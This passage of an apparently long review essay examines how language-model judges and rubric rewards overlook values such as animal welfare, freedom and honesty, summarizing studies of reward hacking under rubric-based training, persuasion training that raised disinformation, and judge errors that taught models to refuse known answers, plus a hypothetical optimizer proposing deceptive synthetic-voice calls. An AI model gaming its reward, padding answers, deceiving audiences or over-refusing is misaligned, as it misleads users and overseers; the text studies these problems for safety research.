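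The best test so far concerns animals. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) had ten models act as travel agents in 13 scenarios. In one, a user asked for an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville without mentioning animals. The agent could choose from seven real options, including a bullfight, a tour of a farm that breeds fighting bulls, a flamenco show and a tour of the cathedral roof. A program recorded what the agent bought.

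An agent choosing at random would have avoided harm to animals 65% of the time. Nine of the ten models did significantly worse, at 19% to 40%, while Claude Opus 4.8 matched chance at 64.7%. The researchers then changed the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, to describe a travel company that cares about "the people, animals, and places" a trip affects. This raised the rates by 17 to 77 percentage points, with Claude Opus 4.8 reaching 94% and GPT-4.1 only 54%. Animal welfare, then, had little effect on most of these models' choices until the prompt mentioned it.

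The comparison with chance exaggerates the problem, as Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge. They deliberately made the harmful option the best match for each request, so an agent that only gave users what they asked for would also score below 65%. A human travel agent might well book the bullfight too, but nobody has measured how often human agents do this. The large effect of the new prompt is more informative, though it may partly reflect how readily newer models follow any instruction. Booking a trip also differs from scoring a plan, although both involve choosing among options described in text.

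The results also varied widely by activity, so it would be wrong to conclude that language models ignore animals in general. On average across the ten models, agents avoided the harmful option 83% of the time when it was swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii, but only 1% when it was a marine park in Orlando. They avoided elephant rides in Thailand 45% of the time and camel rides in Morocco 2% of the time.

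Results from conversations are similarly uneven. In *Do LLMs Hold Their Values?*, Luong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 1,088 conversations that begin with everyday questions, such as which citrus-spray collar to buy for a barking dog. An automated judge scored whether the model brought up the animal's welfare without being asked, and later whether it kept its position when the user argued back. Models held their position best for companion animals, then for wild animals, and least well for invertebrates and for farmed animals such as chickens, which people often write about, but mostly in recipes.

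Luong and colleagues sensibly don't treat every failure to mention harm to animals as a fault, and a model loses points for lecturing someone who wants to season chicken soup. But their ranking of animals is tentative, because three expert reviewers agreed only weakly about how well models had kept their positions. *AnimalHarmBench 2.0*, another test, also scores whether a model mentions large-scale harm to animals when the prompt doesn't raise the subject.

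There is much less evidence about future people. The prompts in *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) ask a model to estimate how good the result of a yes or no vote on a policy would be in each five-year period up to 30 years ahead. This tests how a model uses a long horizon it has been given. There seems to be no published test of whether a judge would consider future people unasked. If the care-home company sells its garden to pay for night staff, today's residents may never miss it, and residents who arrive ten years from now have no one to object for them.

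Experiments have shown that models often leave the interests of some animals out of their choices. They plausibly leave out the interests of future people too, but this is untested.

### Values that accompany something easier to describe

When two values always rise and fall together, a judge can rely on whichever is easier to read from the text. *Value is Fragile* gives two extreme examples of such values separating. In one, a mind values the feelings people enjoy but not the things those feelings are about. It feels that it has made a discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but none of this has happened. In the other, an AI makes real discoveries, but it isn't conscious and nobody is left to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether the second case is possible.

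People who feel that they have friends usually do have friends, and the feeling is much easier to measure. A care home might ask residents to rate their loneliness from 1 to 10. Residents report less loneliness when their children visit more often, so a judge could learn to score plans on reported loneliness alone. An optimizer might then propose daily phone calls in a synthetic voice that imitates a resident's daughter. The calls cost almost nothing, and some residents with dementia would never find out they were fake, but many people would consider them a betrayal.

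The arithmetic of the night staff and floor sensors showed how training can produce such a judge. But writers separate feelings from facts in novels about deceived lovers and in philosophical debates over whether to enter a machine that supplies perfect illusions. So a judge would probably penalize the plan if it described the fake daughter plainly, but might accept it if it said "personalized family-style calls" instead.

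When Fox and colleagues removed a fact completely from a clinical note, their best single-prompt judge ranked the flawed note below the clean one 69% of the time. When another part of the note still referred to the fact, the judge did so only 53% of the time, close to chance. The judge apparently accepted a reference to the fact in place of the fact itself. This is a distant parallel and only weak support, because the fact was still partly in the note, whereas the daughter is not on the telephone at all. We can only guess which values a real judge would replace with their easier companions.

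### Conditions that present technology fixes

Some variables stay constant only because nobody yet knows how to change them. For most of history, no one could identify every person in a crowd, so people planning a public square had no reason to mention anonymity. Face recognition then made it possible for planners to take anonymity away. A judge trained only on older plans would have had no examples from which to learn to give anonymity weight.

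People's own desires may be the most important variable of this kind. When raters compare two care-home plans, the residents' desires are practically the same in both, and only how well they are satisfied differs. The comparisons therefore can't show whether people care about having their desires satisfied or only about having no unsatisfied desires. A plan can achieve the second by changing the desires. Suppose the judge from the first care-home example awards 40 points for freedom whenever residents can go out as often as they want to. If the locked plan adds a drug that removes the desire to go out, it gets all 40 points and scores 135 in total, more than the best open plan's 122.

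Existing ways of drastically changing someone's desires, such as terror, isolation or heavy sedation, usually do visible damage, so a judge can reject them as abuse even if it gives no weight to changed desires. Better drugs, persuasion tailored to each person, genetic engineering or devices connected to the brain might leave people healthy, cheerful and sincerely grateful. To reject these methods, a judge would need to count the change in desires itself against them.

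Idealized approval doesn't automatically solve this, because the answer depends on whose approval the judge estimates. Residents who still want to go out would reject the drug if they understood it, while residents who had taken it might approve. Gradual change makes the problem worse, because each generation could approve of the next small change and the last generation could still have values that the first would have found repellent.

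Developers also can't solve this by instructing the judge to penalize every change in what people want, because people welcome some of those changes. Patients ask for drugs that reduce their appetite, and education changes people's desires in ways they are later glad of. Preserving the values of one period would also preserve its mistakes. The relevant variable seems to be how a desire changed and who wanted it to change, which is much harder to determine from a plan than whether the doors lock.

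All this is conjecture. Novelists and historians condemn brainwashing, so judges may well penalize anything that resembles it. It's less clear whether they would penalize gentle methods that don't yet exist and that few people have written about.

### Why death and tyranny are probably safe

A language-model judge can account for a variable even if everyday options almost never differ in it. Two menus or two staff rotas for a care home almost never differ in whether everyone dies, and neither would turn the country into a dictatorship. Yet a modern language model is very unlikely to give a high score to a plan that would plainly kill everyone or create a dictatorship. Murder trials, obituaries, war histories and political news constantly describe death and tyranny, and the writers usually make clear what they think of them.

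These cases suggest that a variable is most likely to be missing when it rarely changes in text and writers rarely judge the change when it does. Frequent changes give the model many chances to learn what follows from them, including how people react, and even rare changes can teach it that they are bad if writers always condemn them. Without either, pretraining teaches the model little about the variable's value, and comparisons between ordinary plans add nothing. Nobody has tested this inference.

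Here is what it predicts for some variables that people value. The middle columns are guesses, since no one has counted the passages.

| Variable | Changes in text | Writers judge the change | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether residents survive | often | usually | low |
| Political freedom | often | usually | low |
| Staff addressing residents like children | often | seldom | medium |
| Desires altered by brainwashing | seldom | usually | medium |
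| Camels' suffering on tourist rides | seldom | seldom | high |
| Desires altered gently, with no visible harm | seldom | seldom | high |

The rule doesn't cover what a plan's description leaves out. A judge that gives residents' survival enormous weight can still miss a danger that is missing from the description.

The travel experiment gives the rule some support. Brazilek and colleagues used web searches, news articles and Wikipedia to estimate what share of public discussion about each activity concerned its effects on animals. The higher the share, the more often models avoided the activity, with a rank correlation of 0.58. The total volume of such discussion predicted the models' choices less well, at 0.30. Orlando's marine parks, for example, attract a lot of criticism but even more discussion of tickets and opening times.

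This evidence is weak because it comes from only 13 scenarios. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for the first correlation runs from about 0 to 0.87, and the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance. The researchers also measured public discussion, not the text the models learned from. A share of discussion combines how often the animals' treatment comes up with how often writers criticize it, so it can't show whether both parts of the rule matter.

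### How to test the rule

A proper test would start with a list of perhaps 60 variables from sources like Frankena's, written before anyone consults a judge. For a model with public training data, researchers could count how often the text describes each variable changing, and in what fraction of those passages the writer says whether the change is good or bad. They would then write matched plans that differ in one variable and state the difference in neutral words, so that an omission couldn't explain the result. With 64 pairs per variable, as in the earlier example, the test would need 7,680 scores, which would take little compute.

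People would have to rate the same plans, because a judge should react less to things people care less about. If locking the doors lowers a plan's rating by 40 points among people and by 5 points from the judge, the judge's drop is an eighth of theirs. The rule predicts that this fraction will be close to 1 for variables like survival and close to 0 for variables that seldom change in text and are seldom judged there. With 60 variables, a correlation of 0.58 would have an interval of about 0.4 to 0.7, which is narrow enough to be useful.

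The rule would be wrong if judges registered the rarely discussed variables about as fully as the others, which could happen if language models generalize well from a few broad principles, such as respect for what people want. It would also fail if something else, such as how vividly the plan describes the harm, explained the gaps equally well. Half of the rule would be unnecessary if the fraction of passages containing a judgment about a change predicted the results as well alone as it did together with the number of changes.

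Changing the training text would be a stronger test than counting it. Researchers could train two small models on text that is identical except that one version omits every passage condemning a particular practice, then compare how the models score plans that use it. If the scores did not differ, that would be strong evidence against the proposed explanation for death and tyranny. Brazilek and colleagues cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues (2026) that added text instead of removing it. Adding synthetic documents about AI alignment to the pretraining text led models to adopt the position those documents described.

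## Experiments that optimize against language-model judges

Since 2025, several research groups have optimized answers against language-model judges and then measured qualities that the judges did not score. The most informative experiments use rubrics, because a rubric lists what the judge rewards.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

In mathematics or programming, a developer can reward a model for answers that match a solution or pass a test. A question about a sick child has no answer key, so developers write a rubric for it, or have a language model write one. A judge then reads each answer and decides whether each criterion holds. Criteria that describe something a good answer should contain have positive weights, and criteria that describe faults have negative ones. In the version that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*,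 the reward is

reward = (weight of desired features present + weight of faults avoided) ÷ total weight

with every weight counted as positive. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance, 3 for naming three warning signs and 2 for advising a later visit to a doctor. It also attaches a weight of −4 to recommending a drug the patient doesn't need. An answer that mentions the ambulance and the doctor, but no warning signs or drugs, scores (5 + 2 + 4) ÷ 14 = 0.79. Adding three warning signs raises the score to 1. Adding a false statement about diet changes nothing, because no criterion covers it.

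The model in training never sees the rubric. In this case, it writes 16 answers to each question, and the training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer's reward with the group's average. GRPO then makes answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely. Over hundreds of steps, the model learns to write whatever earns a higher reward.

### Judges that misapply the rubric

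Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions. The reward could rise even if the judge gave credit for criteria the answer didn't meet, or if the judge applied the rubric correctly but the rubric left out something important.

To measure the judge's mistakes, the researchers had a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) grade the same answers by the same rubrics, so any disagreement had to come from how the judges applied the criteria. They trained some models with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and others with GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed on 92% in both subjects. Every 25 training steps, they identified the criteria for which the model had newly received credit and calculated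 what share of them, by weight, all three panel models rejected.

| Training judge | Medical: new credit the panel rejected | Science: new credit the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The researchers also tested the medical models on HealthBench, a separate benchmark with rubrics written by doctors. During training against the weak judge, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 and then slipped to 0.277. With the strong judge, it ended at 0.316. The weak-judge score rose and fell like the true value in the recommendation example, but its fall seems to come from the judge's mistakes rather than a missing criterion.

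The judge made three kinds of mistake, in roughly equal numbers: it accepted part of what a criterion required, credited a claim that wasn't in the answer, or accepted something that was only broadly on topic. The care-home judge made the second kind when it treated "managed entrance" as meaning that residents could walk out. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes as the weak one, but in almost the same proportions.

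### A correctly applied rubric that leaves things out

To examine the other fault, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's answers to 500 medical questions with those of the model trained with the strong judge. The three panel models judged each pair both with the rubric and without it. With the rubric, they chose the trained model on 85.8% of the questions. Without it, they chose the original on 78.4%. Neither method produced a tie on 432 questions. On 304 of those (70%), the majority chose the trained model when judging with the rubric and the original when judging without it.

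The same models gave both sets of verdicts, so a difference in ability between judges can't explain the reversal. The rubric-free judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
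| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics are imbalanced. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria by what the judge has to check. Some criteria reward a response for including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Others check for faults, such as false statements or invented details.

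| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Satisfied before training | Satisfied after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of content | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Absence of faults | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

These figures show that mistakes could lower the model's reward only slightly. The extra content raised the reward by about 13.4 points out of 100, while the small rise in faults lowered it by about 0.2. Even failing every criterion about faults would have lowered it by only 4.4 points. The model's average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

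The imbalance arises because someone writing a rubric can list the facts a good answer should mention, but not all the ways an answer can be misleading, rambling or subtly wrong. A planner who could list everything a good care home provides would have the same trouble listing everything it must not do to its residents.

Factual correctness was not entirely ignored, since 3.6% of the weight went to criteria that required the judge to check whether claims were true. But the model could sacrifice correctness while losing little reward, and it did. Conciseness was closer to being ignored, and it fell by far the most. Presence criteria give no reason to keep an answer short, although a few of the criteria about style or constraints may have penalized padding.

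The rubric-free judges' ratings, however, depended partly on their prompt, which defined the five qualities, emphasized factual correctness, and tied that rating to the number of false claims. An answer with twice as many claims and the same error rate would therefore get a lower rating. This seems to have happened. For a given question, answers that satisfied more presence criteria contained more false claims, but the share of their claims that were false was practically unrelated to how many of those criteria they satisfied (a correlation of −0.008). A patient could still be worse off with the longer answer, but the lower rating doesn't mean that each of the model's claims had become more likely to be false.

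The losses were smaller when the same trained model answered HealthBench questions, with its overall rating falling by 0.24 and its conciseness by 1.38. Mahmoud and colleagues consider this consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to the absence of faults. But the model had not trained on those rubrics, and the rubric-free judges scored without them, so their balance cannot have improved the answers. The smaller losses more likely come from the questions, to which the model gave shorter answers.

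By one rubric-free judge's ratings, training with the strong judge instead of the weak one cut the overall decline from 2.26 to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The paper also describes a warning signal that needs no other judge. It measures how closely the model's ordinary answers resemble those it would write if it could read the rubric. In the weak-judge runs, this signal peaked at about the same time as the panel's scores, so developers could use it to decide when to stop training. In the strong-judge runs, it kept improving to the end, even in medicine, where rubric-free judges preferred the original model to the final one. The signal can therefore help developers detect when a judge is misapplying the rubric, but not when the rubric omits something.

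The evidence for the reversal has three limitations. The link between presence criteria and worse answers is a correlation, because nobody changed the balance of the rubrics and trained again. Each setting had only one training run, so chance differences between runs could account for some of the numbers. The reference is also a panel of language models. Medical and science experts confirmed that it applies individual criteria about as consistently as people do, but the paper reports no human check of the panel's overall preferences.

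### Criteria that compensate for one another

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar reversal with three training runs per setting but disputes the explanation. It argues that the main fault is adding up the criteria, which lets an answer make up for a missing essential point with several unimportant ones. In the chest-pain example, an answer that omits the ambulance loses 5 points but can earn 5 for the warning signs and the later visit to a doctor.

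The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured two scores. Coverage is the share of points the answers earn on HealthBench's detailed rubrics, which resemble those used in training. Appropriateness depends on separate criteria that doctors agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case. One criterion was that the answer not bury the referral in text.

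The researchers then changed one part of the training at a time, keeping the wording of the criteria fixed.

| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Criteria added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Criteria added up, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Criteria added up, with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Criteria in groups, each counting only if all its criteria hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
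| One overall score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Answers under the tighter length limit were 42% shorter but hardly more appropriate, so length alone did not cause the decline. Changing how the criteria are combined recovered only 32% to 38% of the lost appropriateness, but this is stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation would be. Incomplete rubrics could explain much of the rest, and the paper contains evidence that they do.

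Before training the model, the researchers edited its answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. These edits work like the matched care-home plans, which differ only in whether the doors lock.

| Edit to the answer | Change in reward (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Reword it without changing the meaning | about +1 |
| Name a relevant item without explaining it | +7.3 |
| Recommend a risky test the patient doesn't need | +0.3 |
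| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |

A needless risky test makes practically no difference to the score because no criterion forbids it. It is an ignored variable of the kind Russell described, and grouping the same criteria can't add a penalty that none of them contains. Deleting the most important advice lowers the score, but by no more than ordinary rewording can change it. Adding one item raises the score by eight times that loss. So the two explanations are compatible, because the rubrics omit some faults completely, and summing the points means that neglecting some things they do include lowers the score only slightly.

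The decline also began earlier than in the recommendation example, where optimization helped for the first half of the process. In a repeat of the medical experiment, appropriateness had already fallen from 55.8 to 35.9 after 50 training steps, and it ended at 23.8. Developers who planned to stop once quality began to fall would have had very little time to notice.

Optimizing a rubric does not always reduce appropriateness, which fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The paper offers little explanation for the increase, suggesting only that the trained models may work new material into a text instead of adding it at the end.

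Rubric-free judges, which Mahmoud and colleagues used to reveal the decline, can also disagree widely. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1% of comparisons and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90%. In medicine, both usually preferred the untrained model, in 66% and 94% of comparisons respectively. The three judges in the earlier study agreed more closely, but a different panel might have found a much larger or smaller reversal.

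### Messages written for simulated audiences

A judge can be a simulated audience that picks the message it prefers, without a rubric or any aim of measuring quality. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had GPT-4o-mini play 20 people with different personalities, who chose between two sales pitches, two election messages or two social media posts. They then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the messages that most of the simulated people preferred. In one version, called text feedback, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. A separate model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for harmful content. The table gives the percentage of messages with each kind of harmful content, before and after training with text feedback.

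| Fault | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.91 → 1.27 | 2.28 → 2.60 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 → 7.23 | 5.08 → 6.41 |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.69 → 29.87 | 23.02 → 24.97 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 → 4.79 | 7.78 → 5.53 |
| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.60 → 1.86 | 0.98 → 1.37 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. The paper emphasizes relative increases, such as 188.6% more disinformation in Qwen's social media posts. In absolute terms, that is about three more posts in every hundred, and most of the other changes are smaller. Llama's social media posts became more accurate, even though the simulated users liked them better.

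The harm is also less closely tied to the audience's approval than it appears from the abstract, which reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Those figures come from different training methods. When Qwen was trained only on winning sales pitches, the audience barely preferred it to the untrained model (its win rate was 0.08 points above an even split), yet misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43%.

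The simulated people saw only the competing messages, not the product description or news article behind them. Some might have cared a great deal about honesty and still chosen a false pitch because they couldn't tell it was false. This is closer to the judge that misunderstands the locked doors than to the one that ignores them. Real customers often can't tell when a pitch is false either. When El and Zou asked people to choose between Llama's pitches from before and after training, people picked the later ones in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%).

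### A wrong verdict on a whole category

A judge can apply the right criterion and still misgrade one kind of case. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used 814 training runs to teach two small models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know." An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" half a point. Answering therefore earned more on average than "I don't know" only when the judge was more than 50% likely to accept the answer.

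The judges were less confident on questions about the capitals of countries that no longer exist, such as Yugoslavia, even though they could identify the answers. One judge gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being correct as the capital of the Roman Republic. It still rejected the answer, because Yue and Vance had set it to accept only answers it scored above 98%, to avoid rewarding guesses.

To find out how much such rejections matter, the researchers replaced the judge with a fixed list of verdicts. The 750 training questions included 12 about former capitals that the model answered correctly before training. They changed only the verdicts on those 12, then tested the models on former capitals that had not appeared in training.

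| Correct training answers rejected | New known capitals that Llama refused to give | New known capitals that Qwen refused to give |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 15% |
| 4 of 12 | 85% | 41% |
| 12 of 12 | 97% | 76% |

Four wrong verdicts among 750 questions were enough to make Llama refuse most questions in a category it knew. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", models trained by real judges gave the right capital for at least 90% of the questions they had refused, so they still had the knowledge. The models had also become stricter than their judges. Llama refused between 62% and 95% of the former capitals that its own judge would have accepted.

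By contrast, when a judge rewarded particular wrong answers during training, the model learned to repeat them, but only 9% of this effect carried over to new questions. A judge's mistakes carried over when they followed a pattern the model could recognize in the question. If the same holds for plans, which is speculative, ignored variables are the worrying case, because a judge that ignores locked doors ignores them in every plan. Yue and Vance tested only short answers, apart from one attempt with a broader task, which was inconclusive because the judges' rejections did not concentrate on particular categories.

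Adding more judges did not help. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three judges in the comparison also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. A majority vote of five judges rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 training answers, and the two models that learned from it refused 85% and 95% of the category. The models' overall accuracy and refusal rate looked normal, so ordinary measurements would not have revealed the loss.

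Judges from different companies share some doubts, probably because they learn from much of the same text. The strong and weak judges in the rubric experiments also made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. Voting corrects only the errors that judges make independently, so a vote among the 25 care-home judges that all ignored freedom would still choose the locked home.

### Which gaps an optimizer finds

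In arithmetic experiments with small models, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) found that training exploited less accurate judges more deeply, with a rank correlation of −0.69 across 12 pairings of model and judge. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) predicted which flaw a model would exploit first by multiplying how often the model already produced a certain kind of bad answer by how often the judge accepted it. The prediction was right in all 12 of the main runs in which exploitation occurred.

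Training can reward only what the model writes, which may explain why these experiments find so much padding and so little that is worse. Answers already vary in length, so training can reward extra content from the start, but it has little chance to reward something the model almost never writes. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, the bad answers they were tracking occurred naturally only once in about 9,200 responses. The researchers had to make these answers more common before training began, and in the runs where they did not, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps.

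The care-home company's model proposed locking the doors at almost the same rate. This suggests that a short training run might never produce that proposal, even if the judge ignored freedom completely. A much wider search would probably find it, and training that began with a model more likely to make such proposals might too. Finding no harmful proposals in a short run is therefore weak evidence that a judge has no dangerous gaps.

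### From answers to plans

All the losses described so far occurred in answers and messages. No published experiment seems to have optimized whole plans of action against a language-model judge, carried them out in reality or in simulation, and measured the effects on things the judge ignored.

The closest work concerns plans for scientific research. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) extracted research goals and ten-criterion rubrics from published papers, then trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to write plans for the goals. An unchanged copy of the original model graded the plans using the rubrics. In a 225-hour study, machine learning experts preferred the trained model's plans over the original model's for 70% of the goals and expected them to lead to better results.

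The judge in this experiment had to check for faults as well as content, and gave a plan credit for a criterion only if the relevant part of the plan violated none of seven general guidelines, including ones against overlooked flaws, excessive cost and ethical problems. That might be why the outcome was better than in the medical experiments, but the studies differ in too many other ways to tell. Goel and colleagues also had to strictly limit the plans' length, because early training runs had made them much longer.

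*PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) took the research question from one part of a paper and the grading criteria from another, so that a model couldn't earn points just by paraphrasing the question. Models trained on its data won 58.1% of three-way comparisons, against 28.2% for models trained on an existing set of science rubrics. This shows that some rubrics make better training material than others, but not whether optimization sacrificed anything that neither set of rubrics covered.

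Nobody carried out the plans in Goel and colleagues' study. Experts judged them only by reading them, so they could object only to problems they foresaw, and they might easily have missed a plan's effect on people outside the project. The judge of a medical answer can read the whole answer, whereas most of what matters about a care plan happens later, to residents the document may not mention.

The losses in answers were also moderate. The trained medical model's overall rating fell by about one point on a seven-point scale, and conciseness, the worst-affected quality, ended at 2.80, above the minimum of 1. In theory, ignored attributes end at their floors only if the search succeeds completely, and these were small models trained for a few hundred steps. The floors were also fairly harmless. Mahmoud and colleagues capped answers at 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so even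 the most padded answer could waste only a few minutes of a reader's time. A plan that locks people in, or spends money a home needs for heating, can do far more damage if its judge has the same kind of gap.

Testing this directly would require an environment that tracks what the judge ignores. Goel and colleagues explain that such experiments are rare because carrying out a plan is slow and expensive, realistic simulators don't exist for fields like medicine, and trial and error in the real world would be unethical if early plans were flawed.

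## Finding the missing variables before optimizing

Matched pairs of plans can show that a judge ignores a variable, but only if somebody thinks to test that variable. Researchers have recently proposed several ways to find neglected variables, most of which work before optimization starts. Nobody seems to have tried them on a judge that scores whole plans of action, so applying them to the care home is an extrapolation.

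### Features that people taught carelessly

People who teach by demonstration rarely attend to everything at once. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone guiding a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee across a table. The person keeps the cup upright but passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether its distance from the laptop doesn't matter or whether the person was too busy to control it.

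Their method starts with ten or so demonstrations and a list of candidate features, such as the tilt of the cup and the distance to the laptop. For each feature, a program measures the spread across the demonstrations and compares it with the spread in simulated demonstrations that either controlled or ignored the feature. A narrow spread suggests that the person controlled the feature, and a wide one suggests that they neglected it. The robot names the neglected features and asks the person to pay attention to them in new demonstrations. It then learns from the old and new demonstrations together, relying on each one mainly for the features the person was attending to.

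In simulations with four features, this generally recovered the true preferences with fewer extra demonstrations than asking about features at random. The researchers also tested the questions on 12 people using a real robot arm. When the robot named the neglected feature, the new demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021, on a scale from 0 for the worst movement to 1 for the best. New demonstrations given without guidance made the reward worse by 0.018. But when the researchers weighted all the demonstrations in the same way, the differences between the conditions were no longer significant. Much of the benefit therefore came from knowing what people had attended to. The robot always named the right feature, so the study with people didn't test how well it could diagnose which feature they had neglected.

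Suppose the care-home company treats ten existing plans as demonstrations. With invented values, the method would give these results.

| Feature | Values in the ten plans | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Safety points | 78 to 82 | controlled |
| Hours of company per week | 2 to 15 | neglected, so ask |
| Free to leave | yes in all ten | controlled |
| Privacy of letters | not on the list | none |

Freedom may be constant because planners protected it or because nobody thought of changing it, and the method would not distinguish between the two. Merker and colleagues mention constant features as one cause of poor teaching, yet their measure counts a narrow spread as good teaching. This mistake matters more for a judge that learned from comparisons than for a robot that learns from demonstrations. The robot compares the demonstrations with other movements it could have made, so a feature that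 people always keep high can gain weight. Comparisons between open homes give the judge no such evidence, and a diagnosis of "controlled" would leave freedom's weight at zero.

The method never examines the privacy of letters because nobody listed it. A longer list would help, but it would also produce more pointless questions. When the researchers added four irrelevant objects to the table, they had GPT-5.2 decide which features mattered and instructed it to exclude any whose importance was unclear. This avoids questions about irrelevant objects such as forks, but it could also exclude a variable that people value and rarely write about.

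### Choosing what to ask

Giving more demonstrations is hard for someone who has already struggled to control every feature. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot instead proposes two movements, and the person picks the better one. The robot's starting beliefs depend on the same diagnosis. It keeps its estimates for features that people taught well, treats all weights as equally plausible for neglected features, and assumes weights near zero for irrelevant ones. It then chooses the pair of movements whose answer should reduce its uncertainty the most, and that pair tends to differ in the neglected features.

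Across 20 simulated set-ups, the resulting rewards were higher than with the standard method, by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one set-up. In a study with 12 people, the new starting beliefs improved the result, and so did telling people which feature to focus on. The researchers again supplied the correct diagnosis.

Some errors in the diagnosis are worse than others. If the robot wrongly treats a well-taught feature as neglected, it discards a good estimate and needs some answers to recover it, as Merker and colleagues observed in their simulations. The error may last much longer if the robot wrongly treats freedom as irrelevant, because it then starts out confident that freedom's weight is near zero and has little reason to ask about it.

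People in this study watched simulated movements because a real arm could hurt someone by carrying out arbitrary ones. A safety filter would have prevented this, but it would also have removed the unacceptable movements from the comparisons. Merker and colleagues cite Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), who report that reward models calibrated on such filtered data give too much reward to behaviour that people reject. A care-home company would have the same problem if it discarded appalling plans before the raters saw them.

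### Creating cases that ordinary plans never contain

Raters can also compare invented cases. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, built EARS, which specifies reward functions for reinforcement learning (RL) without having to carry out a plan. One language model plays a stakeholder and another plays a facilitator. From a description of the task, they agree on a small set of features, write code to measure each one, and guess its lowest and highest values. EARS then creates cases by drawing each feature's value at random from its range, whether or not the combination has ever occurred. It shows a rater pairs of cases that differ in at most two features and fits feature weights to the answers.

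For the care home, the range for freedom would include both "yes" and "no". Suppose, as before, that people value freedom at 40 safety points, the judge's scores don't reflect this, and the raters make no mistakes.

| Open home's safety | Locked home's safety | Raters choose | Conclusion about freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 95 | open | worth more than 25 |
| 50 | 95 | locked | worth less than 45 |
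| 60 | 95 | open | worth more than 35 |

The first answer is enough to change the company's choice. The plan with locked doors has only 13 more safety points than the best open plan, so a judge that assigns freedom more than 25 points will reject it.

Real raters make mistakes, and a judge trained with the Bradley–Terry model and a penalty on large weights adjusts its weights more gradually. In the earlier calculation, freedom's weight had to exceed 0.75. That took three comparisons between equally safe homes, and the first raised it only to about 0.40. If the locked home is 25 points safer and raters still choose the open one, a single comparison raises the weight to about 0.65, and two raise it to 1.08. Comparisons are therefore more informative when raters must give up some safety to choose freedom.

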